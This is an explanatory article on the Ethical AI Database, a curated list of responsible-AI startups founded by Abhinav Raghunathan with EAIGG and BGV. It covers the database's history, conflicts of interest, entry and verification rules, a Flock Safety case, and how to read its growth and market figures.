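# The Ethical AI Database (EAIDB): Its Founding by Abhinav Raghunathan and Its History

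## Why Raghunathan founded the database, and who backed it

The Ethical AI Database (EAIDB) is a public, curated list of startups that sell or build tools meant to make artificial intelligence fairer, safer or more accountable. Abhinav Raghunathan, a data scientist, created it in partnership with the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG), a community of investors, founders and AI practitioners. The venture capital firm Benhamou Global Ventures (BGV) is a founding member of that group and a named partner of the database. EAIDB publishes reports and charts about the companies it lists. Its self-description, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *EAIDB*, distinguishes companies that work on the problems of AI from companies that use AI to solve other problems. The intended readers are founders, investors, policymakers, governments and the general public.

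Much of what these startups sell concerns algorithmic bias. A model that learns from past decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them, for example by letting gender decide who gets a job interview. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) distinguishes allocative harm, where a system unfairly hands out an opportunity or resource, from representation harm, where it reinforces stereotypes about a group. The report calls an algorithm fair when its predictions neither favour nor discriminate against people based on protected attributes such as race or religion. Deleting those attributes from the data does not guarantee fairness, because other inputs can stand in for them, a problem known as proxy bias. For example, an insurance price that depends on the customer's neighbourhood may follow race quite closely.

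Explainability is the ability to say why a model produced a particular output. It is hard to achieve for large neural networks because even their builders struggle to understand their internal workings. Two popular techniques, Shapley values and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Raghunathan's 2022 market study *The AI Ethics Boom*, which BGV republished on its website, notes that experts dispute whether such estimates really explain anything. The study adds that a company using a model it cannot interpret will find it harder to satisfy regulators. This is one reason companies buy governance, risk and compliance (GRC) tools and services, which help them assign responsibility, measure risk and meet rules. GRC suppliers range from software firms such as Credo AI to BNH.ai, a law firm that advises on bias.

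A market map is a one-page chart that sorts an industry's companies into categories. It shows only the companies its maker found and chose to include, so UMNAI, a startup on the list, is generous in describing EAIDB's map as a snapshot of the full ethical AI startup ecosystem. Being on the map is not evidence that a company's product works.

### The founder and his reasons

Raghunathan studied computational engineering and mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin, where he gave a TEDx talk on the dangers of algorithmic bias. He then took a master's degree in data science at the University of Pennsylvania, focusing on fair machine learning. He was still a student there when the market study came out, so EAIDB began as a graduate student's project. By 2023 he was a data scientist at the asset manager Vanguard. His biography in EAIGG's second annual report, *Beyond the Black Box* (2023),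 lists earlier work for the hedge fund Point72, the internet provider Starry and FairPlay AI, a startup that checks lending algorithms for bias. *Abhinav Raghunathan*, a first-person profile on the online-course site Educative, adds the financial data company IHS Markit and says he now works mostly on large language models in asset management.

His career in finance and data science equips him to understand what the listed companies sell, but none of it involved auditing AI products or rating vendors for buyers. He also appears to have supplied the profiles himself, as a contributor or instructor would.

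Raghunathan has given consistent reasons for founding the database. In *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 01* (2022), a column for the non-profit Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he called the field "underrepresented, underfunded, and underrated". He argued that startups had emerged to address the risks of AI but few people knew of them, and that the industry had to become more transparent before founders, investors and policymakers would take notice. He later told the magazine Impact Entrepreneur, in *The Rise of Ethical AI*, that he wanted to draw attention to an underserved group of startups that were trying to limit the damage AI does.

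The market study gives a fuller list of reasons. Investors want to know the AI risks of companies they might fund. Risk and compliance teams inside large firms have to find tools for measuring and managing those risks. The study also mentions regulators, but it predicts that new rules will make the listed companies more important and does not identify anything a regulator would use the list for. The last reason is a moral one, that AI should work for everyone, not just one part of the population. Raghunathan repeated all four reasons almost word for word in his chapter of the 2023 annual report.

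So Raghunathan set out to promote a sector as well as describe it. The two aims can coexist, but promoting the sector affected his analysis. In the June 2022 column, he took the rising number of active startups as proof that the space is "clearly" profitable. That does not follow, because young companies can live on investors' money for years without making a profit. Readers can still use the list to find companies while discounting the optimism around it.

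### When the database began

EAIDB's earliest dated output is a market map for the first quarter of 2022. Raghunathan previewed it in his Montreal column of 5 June 2022, where he described EAIDB as a live database with well over a hundred companies. His biography in the market study says that he "recently launched EAIDB". The republished study is undated, but its place on BGV's website suggests when it appeared. BGV's page *A European Perspective on Enterprise AI Risk* lists the firm's older posts about EAIGG, with two posts on EAIDB above a press release of 21 April 2022. If the list runs from newest to oldest, as it seems to, BGV published both posts after that date.

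Raghunathan's own recollection is consistent with a 2022 launch. In the 2023 annual report he wrote, "When we launched EAIDB 2022, we identified five key categories". He probably meant "in 2022", but a small doubt remains because "EAIDB 2022" could mean that year's edition of something older. Some of the research for a first-quarter map of this size may well have taken place in 2021, though no dated trace of that work has come to light. The evidence supports a public launch in the first half of 2022, and an origin in 2021 remains a plausible guess.

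### The investors' group behind it

EAIGG is slightly older. According to *It's Never Too Early To Get Your AI Ethics Right*, a 2022 interview on the technology news site Protocol, consultants, venture capitalists and AI executives created the group "last September", which must mean September 2021. The sources differ on when it became public: Protocol gives March 2022, while the group's press release of 21 April gives 20 April as the date of its formal launch (EAIGG, 2022). Both may be right if the group had a website or a first publication before its launch event.

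The press release calls EAIGG a "grassroots community platform" and quotes its managing director, Emmanuel Benhamou, as saying that the group "emerged organically". Its leadership looks less grassroots, since its founder and executive director, Anik Bose, is a general partner at BGV. BGV was also a partner in the launch event, where investors from the venture arms of Intel, Qualcomm and other large companies spoke.

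Bose explained his reasons to Protocol in commercial terms. He said that large companies will not buy from a startup they do not trust, and that regulation was coming. He also argued that talented people prefer employers with a purpose beyond money. Finally, he said that a buyer such as Microsoft or Google would examine a startup's ethics before acquiring it, and that a liability found then could cut the price by a factor of ten. He gave no example, so the figure is best taken as an investor's warning.

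The group's first product was a questionnaire for investors and startups, the *Ethics Maturity Continuum*. Its acknowledgements name Bose, Venkat Raghavan and Emmanuel Benhamou of BGV, along with Olivia Gambelin and Alayna Kennedy of Ethical Intelligence, an ethics consultancy that Gambelin founded. They therefore list both EAIGG's managing director and its executive director under BGV's name. Because of this overlap, BGV and EAIGG are not independent endorsers of the database, even where they are listed as two separate partners.

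The questionnaire assesses a company on accountability, intentional design, fairness, social impact, and trust and transparency. For each of these, it describes three levels of maturity, "below", "average" and "exemplary", and recommends a next step. The standard rises with the company's age. A young startup, defined as one that has raised no more than a Series B round, is below average on accountability if nobody is responsible for AI governance, and exemplary if it has a separate head of product management whose duties include it. Once it reaches Series C, a company with such a head of product is rated "below" if it has no outside auditors or advisers. Some of the recommended steps have deadlines, such as 90 days for a young company to document possible bias in its datasets.

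Investors can use the result to decide what to ask of a startup before or after they invest, and Bose told Protocol that he was making sure BGV's own portfolio followed the advice. However, the startup answers the questions itself. Most of them concern who is responsible and what the company documents, so a startup could score well while its model treated people unfairly.

The questionnaire also creates demand for suppliers. It advises companies to buy a dashboard that monitors fairness and to hire independent third parties to audit their design process, and a late-stage company needs third-party tools or frameworks to reach even "average" on fairness. EAIDB's categories include monitoring tools and audit firms, so the investors and startups using the questionnaire could find suppliers in the database. Venture firms could also use it to find young companies to fund. No source says that anyone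 designed the database as a companion to the questionnaire, but the two complement each other closely, and Bose told Protocol that EAIGG planned to compile tools to help companies prepare for regulation.

### What the partnership consisted of

The documented cooperation is modest. The market study describes EAIDB as "developed in partnership with" EAIGG, as does BGV's *Ethical AI Startup Landscape*, a short notice on the firm's website. The study also names BGV as a partner in its closing lines. BGV republished the whole study but was not its original publisher. Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, credits the article to the producers of the Open Data Science Conference. The last documented joint product is Raghunathan's chapter in EAIGG's 2023 annual report, which updates the study for the boom in generative AI. Impact Entrepreneur confirms that EAIGG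 and BGV collaborated at the founding but does not specify what either did.

KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, has an indirect connection to EAIDB. It supported the 2023 annual report, in which EAIDB's founder wrote one of more than two dozen chapters. Bose thanks KPMG in his opening letter but does not say whether the support was financial. EAIGG (2023) announced a strategic partnership with the firm in October of that year, at a summit that BGV and another investor, Forgepoint Capital, co-hosted. Neither the letter nor the announcement mentions KPMG backing EAIDB.

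These articles, biographies and press releases do not state who pays for the database, or whether it is a company, a charity or a personal project. Raghunathan writes of "we at EAIDB", and Impact Entrepreneur mentions a small team with limited resources, but none of the sources names any member except Raghunathan. Most importantly, they do not state who has editorial control. BGV and EAIGG may have lent only their names and a mailing list, or they may have suggested companies or seen the map before it came out.

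It is also unclear whether the partnership still exists. EAIGG has moved on to helping companies adopt AI. BGV reports that in September 2025 it and EAIGG set up a Human AI Advisory Council and released the second edition of an *AI Native Startup Playbook*, about the obstacles startups face in getting large customers to deploy their products. In May 2026 EAIGG (2026) announced a head for Japan, training programmes for executives, and a European platform under Anna Fellander, who had spoken at the 2022 launch as the founder of the AI risk company Anch.ai. Bose and Benhamou still led the group. Neither the 2026 announcement nor BGV's summaries of the 2025 work mention EAIDB. This doesn't prove that the partnership ended, since a press release about expansion need not list old partners, but the partnership has left no visible trace since 2023. EAIDB itself was still producing reports in 2024,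 as shown by Enzai's *Ethical AI database with Abhinav Raghunathan*, a podcast page from a seller of AI governance software.

### Possible conflicts of interest

A list of vendors is more useful when its maker has no stake in them. Raghunathan has worked for at least one company, FairPlay, that he went on to recommend or was recommending at the time. The market study mentions FairPlay only in passing, as an example of a startup concerned with fair treatment in lending. *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 04* (Raghunathan, 2022), published on 31 October 2022, presents FairPlay as an example of a company that specialises in one industry, as the place for a lender to go when a general tool such as Arthur's cannot do the job, and as a model of how to win customers by making loans both fairer and more profitable. The article's byline introduces him as the creator of EAIDB but does not mention FairPlay.

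Raghunathan may have written about FairPlay before, during or after his time there, because the dates of his job are missing. The biography in the 2022 study does not list FairPlay, and the one in the October 2023 report lists it as a past job. Nyne's *Abhinav Raghunathan*, an undated entry on a site that aggregates data about people, describes the role as a data science internship. Such sites are often wrong, but an internship would fit, since he was a student when the market study appeared. None of this shows that he praised the company unfairly. A former intern knows a product better than most reviewers do, and fair lending is an obvious example in an article about specialists. Still, readers in 2022 should have had the chance to weigh the connection.

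Nyne also lists Raghunathan as an AI scientist and manager at KPMG. Enzai calls him an AI scientist too, which fits Nyne's listing but doesn't confirm it. If the listing is correct, he runs the database while working for a firm that sells advice on trustworthy AI and competes with some of the consultancies he lists. That would not show that he worked there when KPMG supported the 2023 report.

BGV has a different interest because a venture firm gains when the companies it owns shares in look reputable. Impact Entrepreneur reports that EAIDB has helped listed companies find venture funding and clients, although it names no company that benefited. BGV could therefore gain if its own investments are on the list. The five startups named in EAIGG's launch release, whose founders spoke at the event, are a useful sample for checking whether they are.

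| Startup at EAIGG's launch | In Raghunathan's 2022 articles | BGV investment |
|---|---|---|
| Evinced | Not named | Yes, according to BGV |
| AiDash | Not named | Yes, according to BGV |
| Zelros | Named as a specialist in fair insurance | Suggested, not confirmed |
| Fiddler | Named as a leading monitoring company | No evidence of one |
| Snorkel AI | Named for its data-labelling tools | No evidence of one |

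BGV's *Cross-border, AI, and Enterprise 5.0* is the source for the two confirmed investments. Neither company appears in the market study or the two Montreal articles, but these name only a fraction of the startups in the database, so either could be on the full list. Zelros, which Raghunathan placed in one of EAIDB's categories in October 2022, still needs checking. BGV's website carries news about it beside news about Evinced, as a firm tends to do for companies it has funded, but the page does not say that BGV invested. Raghunathan also wrote favourably about Fiddler and Snorkel AI, which have no known financial tie to BGV, and this counts against a link between BGV's investments and his coverage. The overlap between the launch event and his examples may only reflect a small industry in which the same companies appear often.

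The only reply on record is a disclaimer at the foot of the market study, directly after the line that names the partners: "Views expressed are the author's only." This separates Raghunathan's opinions from those of BGV and EAIGG, but it doesn't cover the choice of companies, who could propose a startup for the list, or money. It also doesn't address FairPlay, where the possible conflict is Raghunathan's own. No source shows that an employer or an investor ever influenced an entry. Still, a buyer who finds FairPlay, Zelros or a company in BGV's portfolio on the list should get a second opinion from someone with no connection to the company or the database.

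## How a startup gets into the database

The fullest description of EAIDB's entry rules is an undated article in Impact Entrepreneur, probably from 2023. It relies on what Raghunathan and his team told the magazine, and no one outside EAIDB appears to have checked how closely the team follows its rules. Raghunathan's articles from 2022 and 2023 add detail about the definition and the categories. Together, these sources suggest a four-step procedure in which the team finds a company, decides whether it is in scope, assigns it to a category, and looks for evidence that its work is genuine.

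### How EAIDB finds companies

The EAIDB team searches for startups itself. Its self-description, quoted by P2P Foundation, begins, "We methodically source, categorize, and research responsible AI enablement solutions." Funding news, conference programmes and personal contacts are common sources for such a list, but no published description specifies which ones EAIDB uses.

The available sources do not document a submission procedure. In his June 2022 column, Raghunathan directs readers to eaidb.org but does not invite companies to apply. Lumenova AI's *Joining Responsible AI Innovators in EAIDB* (2023) and a similar notice from UMNAI announce each company's inclusion in the database, but neither explains whether the company applied or EAIDB approached it. The website may well have a form or a contact address, but any conditions attached to it, including a fee, are not on record elsewhere.

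Raghunathan (2023) wrote in *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 05* that the companies in EAIDB were "highly skewed toward Western countries" and noted the lack of companies from Africa and South America. Some of that skew must reflect where such startups exist, but some may reflect where the team looks, so buyers in those regions should not count a local supplier's absence from the database against it.

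### Which companies are in scope

In the 2022 market study that BGV republished, Raghunathan's definition of an ethical AI company covers two kinds of business. One sells tools that correct ethical problems in AI its customers already have, and the other sells products meant to reduce bias, unfairness or "unethicalness" in society.

The two halves of this definition admit very different companies. Under the first half, the customer already has an AI system and the startup improves it, as Arthur does when it monitors a model for bias. The second half does not require a faulty AI system. Pave, one of the study's examples, sells pay benchmarks that employers can use to reduce wage inequality, a problem much older than AI. Including Pave fits badly with EAIDB's stated focus on the problems of AI itself. The study also does not define "unethicalness", so whoever compiles the list has to decide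 what it covers.

Raghunathan repeated the definition in his chapter of EAIGG's 2023 annual report, but by the time of the magazine article, EAIDB was applying a narrower test. According to Impact Entrepreneur, a company's core business must be "responsible-enabling", meaning that it helps others use AI responsibly. One fairness feature in a large product would presumably not qualify a company. The article includes both the old definition and the new test without explaining how they fit together. If the new test takes priority, Pave's inclusion is hard to justify, as is that of similar companies, because Pave improves pay decisions rather than anyone's AI.

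EAIDB also concentrates on early-stage companies founded after 2015 and excludes those "beyond Series C", because it reasons that direct innovation happens early in a company's life. Startups typically raise money by selling shares to investors in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product, and the later rounds are called Series A, Series B, Series C and so on, in order. Each round usually raises more than the last. The camera maker Flock Safety raised $45 million in its Series C and then $150 million in its Series D, according to Hypepotamus' *To Fight Crime, Andreessen Horowitz & Other Investors Pour $150 Million*. A company can therefore stay eligible for EAIDB after its Series C but not after its Series D.

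The funding limit is only a rough measure of how young a company is, because a company that lives on its own revenue never reaches it, however large it grows. In October 2022, Raghunathan reported that 23% of the monitoring companies and 22% of the data companies in the database had raised no funding. It is also unclear whether EAIDB removes a company that raises a Series D after joining.

The founding date looks more like a preference than a strict limit. The magazine calls post-2015 companies the "primary focus", and in May 2023 Raghunathan wrote that the mix of companies in the GRC category had been volatile over the previous ten years. This suggests that some of those companies existed before 2016.

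### The categories

A company also has to fit one of EAIDB's categories. The 2022 study had five, and the magazine article lists eight. The table matches the old categories to the new ones. Some matches are inferences from Raghunathan's articles, since he did not publish a conversion.

| Category in 2022 | What the companies do | Example | Category in about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for AI | Protect privacy, find bias in data or generate artificial data | Datagen, which supplies varied facial data | Data for AI |
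| ModelOps, Monitoring and Observability | Watch models for bias and explain their outputs | Fiddler | MLOps and ModelOps |
| AI Audits and GRC | Assign responsibility, measure risk and simplify compliance | Saidot (software), Kairoi (consulting) | AI GRC; Consulting |
| Targeted AI Solutions and Technologies | Tackle an ethical problem in one industry, or offer a different kind of AI | FairPlay (lending), causaLens (causal AI) | Model and Platform Builders; Alternative ML |
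| Open-Source Solutions | Publish free code for testing or improving models | Deepchecks | Open Source |
| None | Test models against attacks and protect them | None named | AI Security |

The new consulting category separates firms that sell advice from those that sell software. In May 2023, Raghunathan reported that the GRC category was split almost evenly between software platforms and consulting firms, so a company looking for software had to sort through many consultancies. These included Ethical Intelligence, whose founder had helped write EAIGG's questionnaire for startups.

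The targeted category had also combined two unlike groups, which Raghunathan's 2023 chapter for EAIGG separates. Startups in hiring, finance and healthcare appear under "Model and Platform Builders", and companies that change the technique itself appear under "Alternative Machine Learning". Their techniques include causal AI, which tries to model cause and effect, and federated learning, which trains a model on data held in several places without moving the data. The chapter also introduces AI security, which Raghunathan defines as "security for AI", not "AI for security". An AI security company might test whether an attacker can insert harmful instructions into the text that a language model reads.

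A startup's category may reveal little about whether its product is fair. For example, a buyer can learn from the alternative techniques category which method a company uses, but still has to ask what the method achieves. Federated learning can help a group of hospitals keep patient records private, but the model they train may still work worse for some patients than for others.

The open-source category fits the entry rules least well. Raghunathan described its members in May 2023 as "of the non-profit or institutional variety", and limits on venture funding have little relevance to such organisations. By October he was also writing about startups that give away a basic tool and charge for larger-scale use, so the category was becoming more commercial.

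### Evidence and the two grades of verification

Once a company fits a category, the team looks for evidence that it does that kind of work. Impact Entrepreneur lists three kinds: active research teams working on subjects such as explainability and fairness, products or services that match one of the eight categories, and the company's social media activity on responsible AI. A company with enough evidence becomes "indirectly verified". The article does not specify how much is enough, or whether a strong product can make up for a missing research team.

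Direct verification requires a meeting, in which the EAIDB team discusses technical details with the founders and "at times" watches a demonstration. The team can ask how a bias test works and notice when a founder can't answer. However, the founders choose what to show, and a product demonstrated on prepared data may perform differently on a customer's data.

EAIDB told the magazine that it had tracked over 260 companies and directly verified around 45% of the full database. If the full database means those companies, the team had met the founders of about 117 and approved the other 143 or so on public evidence alone.

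However, the "tracked" companies may include some that were never admitted to the database. *Ethical AI Groups Spring Up Around the World* (Corliss, 2023) described the database as listing more than 200 startups. If the base is 200, the same percentage gives 90 companies verified directly and 110 indirectly. On either count, more than half of the entries relied only on public evidence. EAIDB saw working products from fewer companies than it verified directly, because only some meetings included a demonstration.

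### Two invented companies

Suppose two researchers founded a firm called Plumbline in 2020 to audit hiring software for bias, and have raised only a seed round. EAIDB might find it through a conference talk or a funding announcement. Plumbline meets the first half of the definition because it helps employers correct the AI they already use. Auditing is its whole business, so it also passes the "responsible-enabling" test, and it is young and small enough to meet the other two limits.

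In 2022, EAIDB would have put Plumbline in AI Audits and GRC. Under the later scheme, it would probably classify Plumbline as Consulting if its staff did the audits by hand, and as AI GRC if it sold software to do them. The EAIDB team would then review Plumbline's website, its founders' papers on fairness and its posts about hiring bias, and could approve it indirectly. A call with the founders would raise it to direct verification. None of the documented steps requires EAIDB to test Plumbline's audits on a model with a known bias.

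A second invented firm, Steadywatch, is the same age and has raised the same amount. Its software alerts a company when a model slows down, crashes or starts to receive unusual data. The market study excludes generic monitoring services like this, so Steadywatch would have to detect biased predictions, or do something similar, to qualify.

That boundary is easy to cross. Raghunathan notes in the study that many companies in the monitoring category present themselves as traditional suppliers with bias-related software as an extra, and that explainability takes relatively little effort to add. Steadywatch could add a fairness dashboard and adopt the label without otherwise changing its business. The later rule about a company's core business should exclude it, but only if someone finds out how much of the product the dashboard makes up.

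### Flock Safety

Flock Safety is a harder case because it was chosen deliberately. The company sells cameras that read licence plates, mainly to police departments and homeowners' associations. The market study lists Flock and another startup, Citibeats, under Targeted AI Solutions and describes them as touching on "very interesting use cases for responsible AI design". Raghunathan does not explain what was responsible about Flock's design. Elsewhere in the same category, he mentions "ethical crime detection" as a field with almost no competition, and he may have seen Flock as part of that field.

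Flock would have failed the later Series C funding limit. Founded in 2017, it was young enough, but it had raised its Series D in 2021. In its *Series E* notice of 15 February 2022, Flock Safety (2022) announced another $150 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Flock was therefore past Series C when the study came out. The study contains no Series C limit, and the earliest account of one is the later magazine article, so this does not prove that Raghunathan broke his own rule.

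The more serious question is whether Flock fitted the definition at all. It does not make other companies' AI more ethical, so it could only qualify as a remedy for unfairness or "unethicalness" in society. Its funding notice gives some support for that reading, claiming "objective" evidence, crime reduction "within an ethical framework" and respect for civil liberties. Indirect verification can easily pick up such language, but it is unknown whether EAIDB relied on it.

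The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a group that campaigns for individual rights, had already published a very different view in a paper on 3 March 2022. In *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, Stanley (2022) argued that customers who bought a camera were adding it to a national network that police could search. He cited tests by the research group IPVM in which Flock's cameras did well overall compared with other products but got a plate's state wrong about 10% of the time. Similar mistakes had led police to stop innocent people as suspected criminals. He also quoted Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, as saying that the company could not stop customers from using the system for immigration enforcement where that was legal.

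The ACLU opposes Flock, but Stanley took his description of the search network partly from Flock's sales material. BGV appears to have republished the study after 21 April 2022, by which time Stanley's paper had been public for weeks. The study doesn't mention the paper or the privacy concerns in it.

The dispute has since grown. In *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, Stanley (2025) reported that local officers were running national searches on behalf of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, Marlow and Stanley (2026) accused the company of misleading local officials. They cite, for example, a meeting in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, where a Flock executive denied that the system produced a heat map of a person's movements.

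Flock says its customers own the data, and Langley points to crimes solved and missing people found (Gioino, 2026, *Flock Safety has been a venture darling*). In August 2026 the company recommended that customers keep data for seven days instead of its earlier default of 30, though each customer can still choose its own period. Marlow (2026) replied in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that one of the announced changes might be an improvement but most fell short.

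In 2022, Raghunathan could have known about the national network, the misread plates and Langley's answer on immigration, but not about the searches that came to light in 2025. It is unclear how long Flock stayed on the list. Neither Raghunathan's October 2022 article on the same category nor his 2023 chapter mentions it, but both name only a few examples. The later funding limit should have removed Flock because it was too far along, not because of surveillance. A younger company with the same cameras would fall within that limit, so only the "responsible-enabling" test could keep it out.

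### Where the vetting can fail

Social media is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. EAIDB wants to exclude companies that merely profit from the word "responsible", but those companies have a strong incentive to post about responsible AI. A small audit firm with confidential clients may post very little. Counting social media activity can therefore favor the wrong company over the right one, especially when nobody meets the founders.

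The products themselves get much less scrutiny. EAIDB is not known to have published an audit of any listed product with a test method and results that a buyer could examine. The known procedure also sets no date for rechecking a company, so a startup that EAIDB approved for its fairness research could close the research team a year later and remain on the list.

EAIDB has acknowledged two other weaknesses. Impact Entrepreneur reports that it faces "pushback" over the definition of "responsible-enabling", though the article does not identify the critics or their objections. The magazine also reports that the small team struggles to keep up with new technologies, which limits how well it can profile the companies. EAIDB said it was committed to raising the share of directly verified companies above 45%.

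## What the database has published and who has noticed

Raghunathan and his team have also published market maps, reports and articles that draw conclusions about the whole sector from the companies in the database. The dated ones run from early 2022 to September 2024.

| Date | Output | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | Market map | Quarterly |
| 2022 | Market study, which BGV republished | Promises quarterly reports |
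| June 2022 to May 2023 | Five articles for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute | Irregular |
| By May 2023 | *State of the Ecosystem 2022* report | Yearly, to judge by its title |
| October 2023 | Findings for the first half of 2023, in EAIGG's annual report | Half-yearly, though the text still promises quarterly reports |
| By September 2024 | Report for the first half of 2024 | Half-yearly |

### From quarterly to half-yearly reports

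In June 2022 Raghunathan described EAIDB's maps and reports as quarterly. UMNAI did the same in its undated notice, which probably dates from around that time because it lists the database's size as over 140 companies. By 18 October 2023, Lumenova AI was calling the reports semiannual. In his chapter for EAIGG, published that month, Raghunathan still promised a report every quarter. But he had used the same sentence word for word in the 2022 market study, and the chapter's findings cover half a year, so he probably hadn't updated the text.

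The Montreal column also covered slightly less than Raghunathan had planned. He had announced a guide to all five of the original categories, but the series' index page, Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Ethical AI Startups*, lists an overview and articles on only four of them. It has no article on the open-source category, and in May 2023 he referred readers interested in that category to the *State of the Ecosystem 2022* report. The series also lacks an article he had promised on alternative machine learning techniques.

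The latest dated record of EAIDB's work is a podcast episode of 19 September 2024, in which Var Shankar of Enzai interviewed Raghunathan. They discussed trends from the report for the first half of 2024, companies' use of generative AI, and staff training in AI governance. The episode notes do not summarise the report's findings. On its own web page about the episode, Enzai credits EAIDB with tracking "real-world model failures". No other description of EAIDB mentions failure data, so the database probably does not include a record of AI accidents.

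No report, map or news item about EAIDB from 2025 or 2026 has come to light.

### How to read the growth figures

Raghunathan's most striking numbers come from the June 2022 column. He counted 28 companies active in 2016 and 153 in 2022, and worked out two growth rates from them:

Total growth = (153 − 28) ÷ 28 = 4.46, or 446%

Annual growth = (153 ÷ 28)^(1/6) − 1 = 0.327, or 32.7%

The second figure is the constant yearly growth rate that would turn 28 companies into 153 over six years. The arithmetic is correct, but the starting number is doubtful because of survivorship bias. Raghunathan took the companies in his database in 2022 and counted those that were already active in 2016. A startup that sold bias audits in 2016 and closed in 2019 would never have entered the database, so it is missing from the 28.

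If 60 such companies were active in 2016 and 32 of them had closed by 2022, the growth from 60 to 153 would be 155% in total, or about 17% a year, roughly half the published rate. The figure of 60 is invented, and EAIDB is not known to have published a count of closures, so the size of the real error is unknown.

The entry rules may have made the problem worse, if they already applied in June 2022. Applied strictly, the preference for companies founded after 2015 would leave almost no companies to count in 2016 except those in their first year. The Series C limit excludes older firms that did well. An error in the opposite direction makes the 2022 number too low, because a small team will miss many startups that are only a few months old. Later counts can add those startups but will still leave out the companies that failed.

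In May 2023 Raghunathan reported that the number of consulting firms in the database had grown by roughly 26% a year from 2019 to 2022, doubling in three years. Some of that growth must be real, since regulation was giving consultants more to advise on, but the count again leaves out any firm that had closed.

The largest figure comes from an undated article in Impact Entrepreneur, which reported that EAIDB had tracked over 260 companies. The article probably appeared between May 2023 and May 2024. It lists consulting as its own category, whereas Raghunathan still treated consultancies as part of GRC in May 2023. A search index stored a copy in May 2024 under the title *Harnessing AI for Social Impact*.

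The apparent 70% rise from 153 to 260, in two years at most, does not measure how fast the sector grew. The 153 were active companies, while the 260 "tracked" ones may include some that had closed or were never admitted to the database. EAIDB had also added a category for AI security, and it may have found older companies it had missed the first time.

### Why another survey found half as many

The venture capital firm MMC Ventures surveyed the same field in 2024 in *The Who's Who in Responsible AI*, the second part of a series. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry for the report, also titled *The Who's Who in Responsible AI* (2024), quotes MMC as saying it explored about 125 companies. That is fewer than half of EAIDB's 260.

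Both totals can be right. MMC sorted its companies into GRC, AI quality, and AI security and privacy. EAIDB's eight categories also include consultancies, open-source projects, companies that build models for a single industry, and companies with alternative techniques. A startup like Pave, which sells pay benchmarks, doesn't clearly fit any of MMC's categories. MMC was also writing one report about a selection of companies, while EAIDB had been adding to its list for about two years. Neither total is an estimate of how many such companies exist, but EAIDB's broader list is more useful to a buyer who needs many candidates.

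In October 2022 Raghunathan reported that 92% of the startups in his targeted category had raised money of some kind, a higher share than in monitoring or data. MMC's survey found that about 75% of its companies had either raised nothing or got no further than the seed stage. Raghunathan's figure makes the sector sound more established because it counts a company with one small seed round as funded, while MMC's groups that company with those that have raised nothing. MMC's measure is a more useful warning for a customer about to sign a three-year contract.

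Raghunathan explained the 92% by saying that investors find specialists easier to understand, because a specialist serves a few types of customer in depth. That is plausible, but age could also explain part of it, since many of the hiring companies in that category date from the mid-2010s and had more time to raise money. Raghunathan also cautioned that funding is no sign of success in such a young industry.

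### What EAIDB found in the market

EAIDB's findings on GRC are the most useful to a buyer, but they seem inconsistent. In the 2022 market study, which BGV republished, Raghunathan wrote that most GRC companies were consulting firms. In May 2023 he reported an almost even split between consultancies and software companies, which suggests a shift towards software, but he also wrote that the mix had moved towards consultancies over the previous three years. These statements can all be true if consultancies had only a slim majority in 2022, or if the team reclassified some companies in between. He gave percentages and charts in the text but no count of companies of each type.

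Raghunathan was clearer about what the software does. Some platforms assess a company's risks against a particular region's rules. Others test a model against criteria the customer supplies, and a third kind brings people from different backgrounds into decisions about the model. He found the products within each group remarkably similar and thought only a few might survive. Nearly all were for managers, not the technical staff who build the models.

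His articles contain two opposite predictions about whether software or advice would win. In the 2022 study he expected clearer laws to favour software, since a program can enforce a precise rule automatically. A year later he quoted Ismael Kherroubi Garcia of the consultancy Kairoi, who thought companies might buy software first, while the rules were changing quickly, and turn to consultants later, when they had too many platforms to choose from. Kherroubi Garcia also argued that there could never be too many consulting firms. He may be right, but he runs or works for one of the firms on the list, and the column relies on several such people for its predictions.

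The decline of new hiring startups is better supported. In the 2022 study, companies selling hiring and pay tools made up a majority of the targeted category. Raghunathan traced them to a wave of concern about biased hiring in the mid-2010s. By October he had said the boom was over, and in his 2023 chapter he reported that EAIDB had found no new companies of this kind since 2020. The team could easily have missed a few recent ones, but slow searching probably doesn't explain three years without any.

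He offered two reasons. One was that hiring has few separate problems for a startup to work on, mainly choosing candidates, setting pay and measuring diversity, whereas finance has many. The other was that personnel departments may be building their own models as the technology gets easier to use. If they are, the decline should not reassure job applicants, because a model built in-house may get less outside scrutiny than one from a vendor.

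Raghunathan also based a forecast on the database's skew towards Western countries. He expected customers in Africa and Asia to buy governance products before any other kind, because they had watched Europe and North America repeat the same mistakes. The database had too few companies from Africa and Asia to offer much evidence about them, so he relied on what he called a strong conviction in the community. He also noted that current products were too expensive for most small businesses.

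Raghunathan reported that companies in the database had raised about as many funding rounds in the first half of 2023 as in the previous year, even though venture investment had cooled and Silicon Valley Bank, a major lender to startups, had collapsed. This is encouraging, but he was comparing the number of rounds, not the amount of money, so each company could have raised less. The database was also growing, so the same number of rounds would mean that a typical company had become less likely to raise money.

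### Two judgements from 2023

The 2023 chapter also compares generative AI with Web3, a loose name for online services built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Raghunathan thought the two were at a similar point in the hype cycle, the pattern in which excitement about a new technology peaks and then collapses before steady use begins. As evidence, he noted that causal AI and federated learning were growing faster than generative AI, though he admitted that their markets were much smaller. The difference in size greatly weakens his argument, because a small market can have a high growth rate after adding only a few customers.

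Later events don't support the comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has advanced and been deployed faster than the benchmarks for using it responsibly have developed. It also cites the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The count covers all kinds of AI and depends on what people choose to report, but a 55% rise in a year is not what one would expect of a fading fashion. The governance companies have also adapted. Enzai now sells software for controlling what AI agents can do, which connects to products from OpenAI and Anthropic.

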